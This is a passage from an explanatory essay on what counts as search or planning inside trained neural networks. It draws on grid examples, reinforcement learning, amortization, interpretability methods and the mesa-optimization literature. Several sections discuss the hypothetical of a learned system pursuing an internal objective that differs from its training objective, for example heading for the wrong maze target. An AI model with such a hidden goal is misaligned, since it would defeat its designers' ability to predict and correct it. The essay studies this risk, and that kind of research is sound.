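# What Counts as Search or Planning Learned Inside a Neural Network

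## Four ways a network can choose well: lookup, heuristics, stored values and search

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, which training adjusts until the function's outputs score well on some task. Some trained networks play chess, solve box-pushing puzzles or write rhyming verse at a level that people reach by thinking ahead, but the networks may not work the same way. A network may have memorised good answers, learned rules of thumb, or absorbed the results of earlier planning, or it may compare possible actions as it chooses. Researchers disagree about which of these count as search or planning, and about whether to settle the question by watching what a system does or by examining how it works inside.

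*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (Rohin Shah, 2018) compares two tic-tac-toe players. One runs minimax, an algorithm that works through the possible continuations of a game, assuming best play on both sides, and picks the move with the best guaranteed outcome. The other looks up its move in a table that covers every position. Both play identically under the normal rules. If the rule is reversed so that three in a row loses, the minimax player still plays perfectly because it takes the rules as an input, while the table player keeps lining up three in a row and loses.

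One can say that only the minimax player ever planned, because only it worked out consequences. One can also say that, while the rules stayed fixed, the word "planned" described no difference in how the players played. In the discussion under Shah's essay, someone raised the further complication that something with a goal presumably filled in the table. The reply was that this goal need not be inside the player.

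In the broadest sense, search means finding an output by exploring a space of possibilities. Researchers disagree about what else it requires. Planning means choosing present actions based on their predicted later consequences. The disputed cases concern planning done when the network makes a decision, not planning done during training.

### One puzzle, four ways to pick a move

A piece on a board of nine squares starts at A2 and has to reach C2. A wall fills B1. Each turn, the piece moves one square up, down, left or right, and a move into the wall leaves it where it was.

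| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | | | |
| 2 | start | | goal |
| 1 | | wall | |

The best first move is right, and four quite different systems all find it.

A lookup table pairs each input with an answer and computes nothing else. Here it needs seven rows, one for each open square other than the goal, and the row for A2 says "right".

A heuristic is a quick rule that usually gives a good choice without working out its consequences. On this board, one natural heuristic is "make an unblocked move that brings the piece closer to the goal", where distance is the number of rows plus the number of columns still to cross. From A2 the distance is two, and moving right cuts it to one. The word "heuristic" can also mean a measure that guides a search toward promising positions. *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (2026) lists this same distance, known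 as the Manhattan distance, among the hand-crafted heuristics used this way for sliding-tile puzzles. So finding a heuristic in a network does not show that the network does no searching.

The third system stores a value for each move from each square, estimating how well things go in the long run after that move. With a penalty of one point per step, the values at A2 are −2 for right, −4 for up and −4 for down, so the system chooses right, the move with the highest value. It needs 18 such values for the whole board.

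Breadth-first search works out each move from a map of the board instead of storing answers. From the current square, it lists every square within one move, then every square within two, and so on until it finds the goal. Then it returns the first step of the route it found. On this board, it finds the goal after listing five squares, including the start.

If the wall moves from B1 to B2, directly between the piece and the goal, the lookup table still gives "right", and the piece bumps into the wall forever. The stored values fail the same way, since −2 is still the highest number at A2. The distance rule allows no move, because right is blocked and both up and down increase the distance from two to three. Breadth-first search lists all eight open squares and returns a four-step detour, such as up, right, right, down.

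If the wall is put back and the goal is moved instead, to A3, just above the start, the table and the stored values both send the piece right, away from the goal. The distance rule takes the goal's position as an input, so it now moves the piece up, and so does the search.

| System | What it stores | Work for one move | Wall moves to B2 | Goal moves to A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 7 moves | one read | fails | fails |
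| Distance rule | one rule | up to 4 comparisons | fails | succeeds |
| Stored values | 18 numbers | up to 4 comparisons | fails | fails |
| Breadth-first search | a map, plus a list of squares found so far | up to 8 squares listed | succeeds | succeeds |

The search succeeded only because somebody had updated its map. With the old map, it too would have driven the piece into the wall. A bigger table would also pass the test. There are 9 × 8 × 7 = 504 ways to place a piece, a goal and one wall on nine squares, and a table with a row for each would play perfectly wherever the wall and the goal were placed. Within those limits, nobody could distinguish the table from the search by its moves alone.

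Such a table is recognisable by its size. If any number of squares may be walls, the nine-square board needs 9,216 rows and an eight-by-eight board needs about 2 × 10²², whereas breadth-first search on the larger board never lists more than 64 squares. Complete memorisation is therefore not a serious explanation of skill on large problems, but a mixture of partial memory and good rules still can be. That mixture is the usual alternative explanation when someone claims that a network has learned to plan.

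### What happens inside a network

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. These intermediate numbers are called activations. The weights are fixed after training, but the activations depend on the input. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

In a feed-forward network, each layer acts once per pass, so the design fixes the number of successive steps, however hard the input is. A recurrent network uses the same layers repeatedly and carries activations from one round to the next. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent's three recurrent layers run three rounds of computation, or "ticks", before every move.

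The grid example shows that a network can search without recurrence. Suppose a network holds one activation for each square, and each layer lets a square read its neighbours. If the goal starts out marked, the first layer marks the squares next to it, the second marks their neighbours, and with the wall at B2 the mark reaches the piece's square after four layers. This is breadth-first search run backwards from the goal, on all squares at once. At least under this scheme, the fixed depth limits the length of the route, so a ten-step detour would need ten layers.

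Most language models use a feed-forward design called the transformer, which *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes plainly. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers that the layers then refine. Attention lets each position use information from earlier positions but not later ones. The model then converts the last layer's numbers into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Each pass yields one new token, which the system appends to the input before running the whole model again. A language model could therefore plan in its activations during a pass or in the text it has already written and can read back.

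### Learning from reward, with and without a model

Networks that play games often learn by reinforcement learning. An agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. The agent's policy is the mapping from what it observes to what it does. All four grid systems are policies, so calling a system a policy doesn't specify how it chooses its actions.

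The main division in the field is between model-based and model-free agents. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, put it in terms of a drive to work. A model-based driver has learned that turning left leads to Cedar Street, and that Cedar Street is the fastest way. A model-free driver has learned only that turning left at this junction is good. Formally, a model-based agent keeps estimates of T, the chance that action a in state s leads to a new state s′, and of R, the reward for getting there, and it computes the value Q of an action when it needs it:

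Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + max Q(s′, a′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Since Q appears on both sides, the calculation unfolds into a tree of possible futures. A model-free agent skips the tree and corrects a stored number after each experience. In Q-learning, a standard method, the correction is:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

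Here r is the reward just received and α sets the size of the correction.

The stored values on the grid are those of a model-free agent, and the formula shows how it would recover from the moved wall. If the agent keeps learning, with α = 1 and a reward of −1 per step, the first bump lowers the value of "right" at A2 from −2 to −3, because the piece is still at A2 and the best value there is still −2. A second bump lowers it to −4, level with up and down, and a third may be needed to break the tie. When the piece finally moves up to A3, the old values there are the same for stepping back down as for going on, so it may well turn round. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) describes the general pattern. Cached values are quick to read, but after a change the agent has to relearn them through experience. An agent with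 a model only has to edit it where the route is blocked and can then calculate the new values, but this takes more time and computation each time it chooses.

The term "model-free" is ambiguous. Morris and Cushman use it for an agent that neither stores nor uses information about what its actions lead to, though they add that the line is not always sharp. Bush and colleagues use it for an agent without an explicit world model, meaning a component built to predict how the environment responds. An agent that learns a model somewhere in its weights during training can therefore be model-free by Bush and colleagues' definition but not by Morris and Cushman's. Whether model-free agents can learn to plan is an open question only under Bush and colleagues' definition, because Morris and Cushman's excludes planning.

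### Search in a program, and search paid for in advance

A search can list every line of play on a small board, but in a game with thirty legal moves a turn, looking four moves ahead means 810,000 lines. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes the classical solution, which dates from the first designs for computer chess. A search function looks ahead, and an evaluation function gives a numerical score to the positions it reaches. Minimax programs tried all moves, because one that looks harmless may lead to an attack many moves later.

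Monte Carlo tree search, which appeared in 2006, samples possible continuations instead. It builds a tree of positions by repeating a cycle that starts from the current position. In each cycle, it follows moves that have done well so far, with some preference for those it has hardly tried, until it adds a new position at the edge of the tree. It then plays to the end of the game with a fast, crude policy and uses the result to update the average score of every move along the path. When time runs out, it chooses a move based on these statistics, often the one it has visited most. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined this method with trained networks and beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016.

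In AlphaGo, the search is ordinary program code, so it is clearly there. The hard cases are networks that run without such code, where any search would have to be learned in training and built into the weights.

The main alternative explanation for such networks is amortization, which means doing a computation during training so that the network can later produce the result in one quick pass. For example, one could run breadth-first search on all 504 one-wall boards, train a network to reproduce the first moves, and then discard the search. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) traces the word to its ordinary sense of spreading out a cost. It reports that in one image-modelling task, a trained network took 0.4 milliseconds on a batch of 1,024 optimization problems that took 8 seconds to solve from scratch to the same quality. Amos calls a model fully amortized if, once trained,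 it produces solutions without evaluating the objective, the measure used to compare solutions. A semi-amortized model does evaluate the objective, usually while improving a first guess over several rounds.

Amortization can make a search procedure unnecessary. *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner* (2026) describes a solver for completion puzzles with many clues. The solver puts a neural network inside a classical search procedure and has room for a learned search component. Adding that component did not change accuracy, because the network was already producing the whole solution. Someone who saw only the design could wrongly conclude that the system depends on its search machinery.

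The reverse mistake is also possible. Amortization describes when a computation was done, not what the network does during its one pass. A network trained on the answers of a search might have learned rules of thumb, or something like the spreading mark on the grid.

### Tools for looking inside

To find out which, researchers read activations and interfere with them. Four techniques recur in the experiments on planning.

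A probe is a small classifier trained to read specific information from a network's activations. On the grid, one might train a probe to predict, from the activations before the first move, whether the piece will later cross B3. The probe could compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. Bush and colleagues guard against this by using probes with as few as 160 parameters and comparing them with probes that see only the raw board. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) points out that even an accurate probe does not prove that the network uses the information. A probe's failure is also inconclusive, because a linear probe misses information that the network encodes nonlinearly.

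Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in an activation. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, which a model completes with "Paris", and one about the Colosseum, which it completes with "Rome". The experimenter runs both prompts, then reruns the Colosseum prompt with a single activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation carried enough information to change the answer. If nothing changes, the relevant information was somewhere else. In the grid example, the experimenter would copy activations from a run with the wall at B2 into a run with the wall at B1, and check whether the network's choice changes from "right" to a detour.

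Ablation is a blunter method in which the experimenter removes a component's contribution, in the simplest case by setting its output to zero, and measures what gets worse. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses zero ablation alongside the other three methods on a network that classifies particle jets, so these methods are not limited to language models. A drop in performance shows that the network relied on the component, but not what the component does. The drop may also occur because zeroing the output creates a state that might never have occurred in training.

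One can also read a provisional answer from a middle layer by applying the model's final conversion step early, a method usually called the logit lens. Later layers may overwrite that answer, and information that matters in those layers may not appear among the top candidates. Lincroft and colleagues give an example of the second limitation. Midway through the Eiffel Tower prompt, the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the state at "Tower", yet copying that state into the Colosseum prompt is enough to make the model answer "Paris".

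### The rival criteria

None of these tools can establish that a network plans without a criterion for planning, and the proposed criteria differ widely. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A criterion based on results requires only that a process reliably reach a small set of target states from many starting points, despite disturbance. Behavioural accounts consider how a system handles harder problems and whether extra computing time improves its choices. Revaluation tests, which come from animal psychology, change an action's result or the value of that result and check whether choices change at once. An older definition in reinforcement learning requires the agent to consult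 an explicit model of the world. Retargetability requires that the problem-solving machinery still work when given a different goal. Bush and colleagues require an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence, but allow any method of prediction.

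## Search as generating options and scoring them against an objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* calls a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" of outputs, policies, plans, strategies or similar elements for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Most later arguments about learned search start from this definition and concern what one of its terms requires.

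This definition of search has four parts. The search space is the set of options the system could choose. The candidates are the options it represents while working toward an answer. The evaluation scores the candidates, and the objective is the standard for those scores, which the system must represent internally. Breadth-first search on the nine-square board has all four parts. It builds partial routes, checks whether each has reached the goal, and keeps the goal's position on its map. The lookup table never represents an alternative to the move it returns. The system with stored values is harder to classify because it compares moves by their scores but doesn't record where the goal is.

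By this definition, gradient descent, the usual training method, is also an optimizer. It searches through possible weights by repeatedly adjusting a network's weights in the direction that most reduces its error. Hubinger and colleagues call gradient descent the base optimizer and the measure of error it reduces the base objective. If gradient descent produces a network that itself runs a search, that network is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), and the objective it uses to score options is its mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective, while the mesa-objective is whatever training happened to find.

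Some learned systems clearly qualify as search. TreeQN, a reinforcement learning agent, runs a tree search over its internal representation of states to compute the value of an action. Its designers built that search in, but Hubinger and colleagues use it to illustrate what an ordinary network might learn on its own. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, describes a mesa-optimizer as a model that searches for a good answer by planning instead of memorising one for each situation, and adds that training on next-word prediction could produce such a model.

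### Why the definition concerns internal structure

Hubinger and colleagues argue that whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, whatever its behaviour achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search, because its designer did the searching. An observer could describe the cap as maximizing an objective, but only a trivial one, such as an objective that assigns one point to whatever the cap does and zero to anything else.

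Researchers care about the algorithm because knowing it would help them predict what a network will do. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Evan Hubinger describes a network trained on small mazes with a green arrow at the end of each. The network is then tested on larger mazes with the arrow at a random place in the middle. If it can solve the larger mazes at all, it may go to the end or to the arrow. Researchers can't tell which from its behaviour in training, because the arrow was always at the end. They could predict this if they knew the objective the network uses to score routes. The safety worry is that a network could stay good at navigating mazes but head for the wrong place.

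The host, Daniel Filan, objected that a behavioural definition should be easier to reason with, because gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour and nobody can say much about what networks do inside. Hubinger replied that when two networks behave identically in training, the training method's inductive biases, its leanings toward some kinds of solution over others, determine which one it produces. These biases act on the internals, so estimating how often training will yield optimizers requires knowing what an optimizer looks like inside and how simple it is.

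I find this a good argument against relying on training behaviour alone, but a weaker one for making search the dividing line. A network with no search, only a rule like "follow the walls, and go toward anything green", could also end up at the arrow. Hubinger and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, where they assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

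### Whether training would produce such a search

Hubinger and colleagues give two main arguments that it would. One concerns varied environments. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. Suppose training can spend P bits in total, and the environment contains N kinds of situation, each needing its own policy. Building a network that does x bits of searching per decision costs f(x) bits of training, and the rest of the budget is spread over the N situations. Each situation then receives

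(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose the total budget P is 10,000 bits, and spending x of them on search yields f(x) = √x bits in every situation, while the rest are divided evenly among the situations for tuning. With ten situations, the best choice is x = 25, which raises the total per situation only from 1,000 bits to 1,002.5. With 1,000 situations, tuning alone gives 10 bits each, while spending the whole budget on search gives 100. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable simplifications. The most important is the assumption that situations share nothing, since heuristics work by exploiting what situations share.

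The other argument is about compression. A list of every turn through a long maze takes more space than a program that can solve any maze. A training method that favors short descriptions strongly enough might therefore produce a general maze solver even if the network was trained on only one maze. *Searching for Search*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, makes the same point about chess, where a program far shorter than a book of openings could, in principle, find the same moves by looking ahead. *Institutional AI* (2026) still lists compression among the pressures that make mesa-optimizers likely in capable systems.

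The 2019 paper also gives reasons why training might not produce search. A penalty on running time favours amortization over search. Gradient descent works by small improvements, so it may not reach a complete search algorithm if a partial one is useless.

Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, disputes the compression argument. Vendrov defines search as a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best, and counts a process as more search-like the more candidates it considers. Such programs are short, but they can take a lot of computation to run. Bogosort, which shuffles a list until it is in order, may be the shortest sorting program, but it is extremely slow. Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent instead adjusts a computation of fixed size; Vendrov's example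 allows 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Any computation or memory used to score bad candidates can't be used to run a better policy.

*Searching for Search* adds a difficulty specific to transformers. Their layers do not share weights, so a transformer that needs its evaluation function at five depths in the network must learn it five times. A search program is short only in a language with loops, so encoding search in a transformer's separate layers takes a longer program.

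Vendrov made an exception for domains with few regularities to exploit, such as random mazes. John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, pointed out that there are general methods for producing heuristics. One is relaxation, which drops some of a problem's constraints and uses the solution of the easier problem as a guide. For example, if one ignores the walls on the nine-square board, the length of the shortest route is the Manhattan distance. The classical algorithm A-star uses such estimates to decide which partial route to extend next. In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Vendrov conceded that this was a strong argument for expecting something like A-star inside trained networks, despite the computation it requires.

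Wentworth had also argued that search is useful because it can call itself on smaller problems, but Vendrov accepted this only for recurrent networks. Vendrov still rejected the compression argument, saying that trained networks generalise because weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours solutions whose squared weights have a small sum, and that such solutions need not have short descriptions. Lucius Bushnaq replied that the two kinds of simplicity may turn out to be nearly equivalent, which Vendrov agreed would matter a great deal if true. Bushnaq then sketched an argument that weight decay should steer training toward networks with fewer independent features. That would be a kind of simplicity, though Bushnaq was not sure that it amounts to having a short description.

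Neither side had measurements of how strong these pressures are, but both sides' arguments imply that learned search is more likely when situations vary widely, shortcuts are scarce, and the network can reuse the same machinery several times before acting. A recurrent agent solving puzzles fits that description better than a language model producing one token, so it is a better place to look first.

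### What "explicitly represented" demands

On the AXRP podcast, Filan described to Hubinger a maze program written by a bad programmer. It has a variable named "my_utility", set to the length of the path, and a function named "my_maximizer", which actually minimizes, so the program reliably finds the shortest path. Filan asked whether its objective is a long path, as the names suggest, or the short path it finds. Hubinger answered that the objective is the negative of "my_utility", because that is what the program selects for. Someone whose tools revealed the names but not how the program works would get the objective backwards.

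For Hubinger, a system has an explicit objective if a correct description of its mechanism includes a standard by which it selects, even if that standard is not a labelled item that can be extracted and read. This is looser than the wording of the definition suggests, and it is hard to say what it rules out. Any network that ranks options has something in its weights that determines the ranking. If that counts as an explicit objective, the stored values on the grid have one as well. A strict reading, which requires the objective to be separable and legible, may exclude most of the systems people worry about. But the hope of finding the objective and predicting behavior from it depends on something close to the strict reading.

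Hubinger and colleagues use humans to illustrate mesa-optimization. Evolution is the base optimizer and reproductive fitness is its objective, but people pursue other things and sometimes decide not to have children. Filan asked whether people are really searching over options when they jump at a loud noise, turn up to an interview because it is in the calendar, or cook because they are hungry. Hubinger replied that nobody could run a large search before every muscle movement, but that people do sometimes compare strategies and choose among them, and may revise their habits by doing so. He called humans real but "relatively non-central" mesa-optimizers.

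That reply is reasonable, but if a system counts as an optimizer because it searches now and then, its objective predicts only the behavior that those searches shape. The rest follows from habit, so an observer would need to know the system's habits to predict it.

### Searching without listing solutions

The usual examples of search algorithms generate complete or partial solutions, score them, and use the scores to refine the set. *Searching for Search* observes that people rarely work this way, and suggests asking instead what narrows down the options. Choosing one option from 2^N takes N bits, so choosing from about a million options takes about 20 bits. A description of the problem that leaves only 32 options worth distinguishing supplies 15 of those bits before any option is scored.

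People can plan by comparing things that are not solutions to the original problem, and may judge them by a standard that doesn't involve the final goal. Skilled chess players remember a group of pieces as a single unit, which makes them much better than novices at recalling positions from real games. The advantage disappears on random boards, so their way of seeing the board must leave out most possible arrangements. A player may also search through threats instead of moves, since every workable plan has to deal with a serious threat. Similarly, someone planning a long journey can decide early that it will involve a flight and a trip to the airport, almost regardless of the destination.

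An experimenter who looks for complete plans inside a network could therefore miss a search that takes another form. For example, the feed-forward network for the grid searches by spreading a mark outward from the goal. Its layers hold sets of marked squares and never a route, so a probe for candidate routes would find nothing.

Defenders of the 2019 definition can answer that its list of elements ends with "or similar", so threats, sets of squares and partial solutions can all count as candidates. I think this reading is right, but it means we learn less from a failed experiment. According to the essay, someone trying to test whether a network proposes candidates often ends up testing whether it proposes them in a format that a linear probe can read.

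### The grandmaster with one second to move

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that a trained network probably would not contain a distinct search module. It compares current networks to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. The grandmaster probably doesn't run a tree search and instead relies on heuristics. Those heuristics were formed over years of play, including many explicit searches with more time on the clock, so the chosen move approximates the result of a search.

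The essay predicts that networks will use mostly heuristics, with fragments of optimization mixed in. A feed-forward network that used each layer for one step of tree search would probably play worse than one that used its layers for good heuristics. Fragments of search may still appear, for example if one layer represents the results of several actions and a later layer compares them.

The essay claims that the hurried grandmaster is not optimizing at that moment, but also that current transformers, which supposedly resemble the grandmaster, already do some mesa-optimization. Both claims can be true only if mesa-optimization comes in degrees, as the essay concludes. On this view, GPT-3 does a little more of it than GPT-2, and no threshold separates models that search from models that do not. This may be right, but neither the essay nor Hubinger and colleagues' definition provides a way to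 measure the degree.

The essay makes testable predictions, one of them about the knapsack problem, where the goal is to pack the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. Dynamic programming, a standard solution, first finds the best value for every smaller limit and then builds the answer from those. The essay predicts that networks trained on small knapsack problems will not rediscover this procedure. It also predicts that a general language model will use different circuits for chess and Go, even though one search algorithm could play both. A reader replied that the knapsack result should depend on size, since a network with more layers than the largest weight has room to carry out the procedure. In the same discussion, an author wrote that finding dynamic programming in such a network would change their view considerably.

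Another reader thought evidence against the essay already existed. In experiments, 12-layer transformers saw examples in the prompt and then predicted new cases about as well as a small network trained on those examples for 5,000 steps of gradient descent. Averaging the nearest examples could not explain this result. In related work on linear problems, a probe could partly recover the correct weights from the transformer's activations, and seemed to do so better in later layers, as it would if the model were refining an estimate. These results are suggestive, but a model could match the results of gradient descent without performing it, and a good stack of heuristics would also produce a better estimate in each layer.

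### How many candidates, and what counts as scoring them

Oliver Sourbut's *Deliberation Everywhere* divides decisions into proposing options, promoting or demoting them by some criterion, and acting on the outcome. A system that only ever produces one option is merely reacting. Examples include a thermostat and a single step of gradient descent, which computes one direction and takes it. Gradient descent is also one of Vendrov's central examples of search, because a whole run evaluates the objective at many points. Sourbut treats the run as a chain of reactions that steers toward low error, and attributes its success to the quality of its proposals. Natural selection works the opposite way, through an enormous amount of testing of nearly random proposals.

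For Sourbut, a single proposal can be enough if the system evaluates it. In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Sourbut describes a practised problem solver who thinks of one method, decides that it will work, and uses it. This counts as deliberation because the solver could have rejected the method and looked for another. The same episode scores very low on Vendrov's scale. Sourbut's version seems to me more useful for experiments, since a researcher can insert a bad proposal and see whether the system rejects it.

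A game-playing network might output a score for each of ten legal actions, with ordinary code then picking the action with the highest score. Sourbut accepts this as a very basic kind of deliberation, but notes that programmers supplied both the list of actions and the rule for choosing. Training supplied only the scores. Under the 2019 definition, whether this counts as search depends on how the network produces the scores. If it predicts what each action leads to and evaluates the result, it is searching, and picking the highest score is the last step. If the scores come directly from rules of thumb, the system compares numbers without applying an objective to the actions. The code picks the highest score in both cases, so that step isn't evidence for or against search.

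Least squares is the opposite case, with a clear objective and no candidates. Suppose we want the line y = w × x that best fits the points (1, 4) and (2, 3). The sum of squared errors is 10 for w = 1, 5 for w = 2 and 10 for w = 3, so a program that tried these three would choose 2. The formula (1 × 4 + 2 × 3) / (1² + 2²) = 10 / 5 = 2 gives the best of all possible values without trying any. With several unknowns, the same calculation involves inverting a matrix. Sourbut calls matrix inversion a powerful heuristic and denies that it is search, and Vendrov says much the same of a related method for solving equations directly. I agree with them under the 2019 definition, because although the objective was used to derive the formula, a system that applies the formula neither represents alternatives nor scores them.

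An image classifier also ends with one score per label, so Sourbut allows that one could make the same case for it as for the ten actions. *Searching for Search* discusses classifiers for a different reason. Layer by layer, a classifier reduces a vast range of possible images to a single label, which looks like optimization if optimization just means converging on a small target. Hubinger and colleagues say that classifiers do not, in general, optimize. That seems right, because narrowing by itself is easy. A program that reports whether a number is even reduces infinitely many inputs to two outputs. The attention mechanism in transformers is a less clear case, because it scans many positions and gives more weight to some. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* says this might technically satisfy the definition but calls that an unhelpful way to think about transformers.

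### Whether "search" picks out one thing

These cases may be hard to classify because the word "search" covers such different procedures. One is to generate many random options and discard the bad ones. Gradient descent keeps a single option and modifies it. Binary search, which can be used to find a name in a directory, starts with every option and repeatedly removes half of those left, without scoring them one by one. A definition that covers all three has to be something like "begin with some options, use the input to change them, and stop at one", and almost any network fits that. A narrower definition gives the experimenter something to look for, but then a negative result may only mean that the network searches in some other way.

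A more modest plan is to look for parts of a search, such as scoring an option or eliminating one. These are easier to define and might show how the parts fit together. Finding them would not prove that the network performs a full search, since the ten scores already include the scoring. Finding a full search would not always be worth the effort either. Researchers wanted to find one mainly to learn a network's overall objective, and a network that runs many small searches by different standards may not have one.

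Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, has moved some way toward this position. Mikulik separates two claims that the paper combined: that trained agents are well described as optimizers, and that an agent's goals can differ from the standard training used to select it. Mikulik is happy to drop the first and regards the second as the main point. In a later review, Mikulik called the name "mesa-optimisation" a mistake and suggested "learned goal-directedness" instead. Abram Demski had objected in *Selection vs Control* that the definition leaves out controllers such as thermostats, which steer toward a result without comparing alternatives. Dropping the search requirement would let such systems in, but would require another way to tell what a system's goal is.

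## Optimization defined by results instead of internal computation

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines optimization by where a system ends up, whether or not the system searches. It describes an optimizing system as a physical process that moves predictably toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set of starting points, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. Flint calls the larger set the basin of attraction, a term from dynamical systems theory.

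### Target, basin and recovery

One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with an estimate x, say 1, and measures the error as (x² − 2)². At each step it subtracts 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2) from x, which slightly reduces the error. The first step takes x from 1 to 1.004, and eventually x settles at about 1.414. If someone pauses the program and overwrites x with 3, the next step gives 2.916, and x still ends at 1.414. Most programs would crash or return a wrong answer if someone changed a variable partway through.

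Here the target set is a single value, the basin is the set of estimates that lead to it, and overwriting x is the disturbance. Flint puts every number the computer can store in the basin, but some of them don't lead to the target. From −1, the program goes to −1.414, where the error is also zero. From 30, it overshoots to about −78, then to about 1,800, and the numbers keep growing. Flint does say that every basin has an edge, and a claim that a system optimizes is hard to assess until someone has looked for that edge.

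Flint's other main example is a group of people building a house inside a sealed chamber, with materials, food and a blueprint. If someone removes a few walls, the builders replace them. The targets are the arrangements of matter that include a house matching the blueprint, and the basin is every arrangement with healthy builders and usable materials. Billiard balls in motion are a contrasting case because, although they also come to rest, nudging one ball changes where they stop.

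Flint's definition applies to a whole system, such as builders together with their building site, and doesn't assume that one part of the system optimizes another. For example, a tree grows back toward its full size after losing branches, but no part of the tree is the optimizer. The claim that a neural network is an optimizer is therefore incomplete until someone specifies what the network is connected to.

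The lookup table for the nine-square board brings the piece to C2 from any of the other seven open squares, even if someone moves the piece to another open square along the way. The table and the board together are therefore an optimizing system, and so are breadth-first search and the board. If the wall moves to B2, the table fails, but a search with an updated map still works. For Flint, this is a difference of degree. A system is more robust when it can withstand more kinds of disturbance, and larger ones.

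### The case for judging by results

Abram Demski gives the most direct argument for this approach in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, which is that two systems equally effective at bringing about a bad outcome are equally concerning, even if only one of them searches. Demski describes a continuum that runs from brute-force search through binary search, calculus and decision trees to lookup tables. Nobody has a principled way to decide where on this continuum search ends, and someone worried about consequences doesn't need to decide.

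Results are also easier to test. An experimenter can move the piece, block a corridor or start the agent somewhere new, and count how often it still arrives, without interpreting any activations. In a comment on *Selection vs Control*, a co-author of the 2019 paper agreed that a purely behavioural distinction would be good to have, since behaviour does the damage, but said the group had not found one. They settled on search partly from an intuition that a system which selects by some standard will keep selecting by it on very different inputs, whereas a system that only steers well may stop working. The commenter had low confidence in this.

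That intuition is crucial because behavioural tests cover only the disturbances somebody thought to try. If internal search makes behaviour on untried inputs more coherent, even people who care only about results have a reason to examine the internal computation. Demski makes a related point that unless a system represents its goal explicitly, there is little reason to expect its various mistakes to push towards the same outcome.

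Testing by results also requires running the system. In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, Filan wants a definition that can be checked from an algorithm's source code, partly so that people can avoid running dangerous optimizers. This objection is serious for a system that might do harm during the test, but it hardly matters for a small agent in a simulated maze.

### Selection and control

Demski uses "selection" for processes that can try any option, find out how good it is, and then try another. Trying a bad option only wastes time, because only the final output counts. Control processes can't test options this way. They act on the actual world, each action affects what is possible later, and they follow only one path. To say that a controller hit a small target, an observer has to imagine the paths it could have taken instead.

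A thermostat is a controller that reads the temperature and turns on the heating when the room is too cold, without comparing what would happen with and without heating. Ordinary thermostats store the target temperature, but Demski points out that a more complicated controller could steer just as well without storing its target in any single place, and plants seem to work this way.

A guided missile might keep a simple model of where its target is and use a formula to calculate its steering from that model. Demski isn't sure that real missiles work like this. A missile that did would have a world model and an objective represented in that model, but it wouldn't be an optimizer under the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which requires an internal search through options.

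Chess programs combine selection and control. In a real game, the program is a controller because it can't take a move back, but before each move it runs a selection process over many possible moves. Demski eventually suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system instead of two kinds of system. John Wentworth makes a similar distinction in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*. A route planner searches a map, while water running downhill finds its course on the ground itself.

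Seen from outside, a single forward pass is control. The network receives one input and produces one output, and if that output is a move in a game, the network cannot take it back. Internally, the pass contains a selection process, as the chess program does, if some layers represent several moves and later layers score them. Otherwise the network is more like the missile with its formula. A network that runs five steps of gradient descent before acting is a borderline case. A participant in the discussion *Does it need to be either "pure search" or "no search"?* declined to call it very search-like, because whatever set up the starting point and the error signal would have done nearly all of the optimization.

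How far a network can get by control alone depends on the task. *Searching for Search (old)*, an early draft of the Conjecture essay, compares two extremes. On a hill with one peak, a climber who can see only the neighbouring ground reaches the top by always stepping upward, and exploring other paths would add little. When reversing a cryptographic hash, a function designed to be hard to invert, a wrong guess gives no information about any other guess. Mazes fall in between because they have plenty of structure, but it is hard to tell early whether a path leads to the exit. Success in a maze is therefore better evidence of search than success on the hill, though a network that has learned enough about the mazes could still succeed without searching.

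### Bottle caps, balls and classifiers

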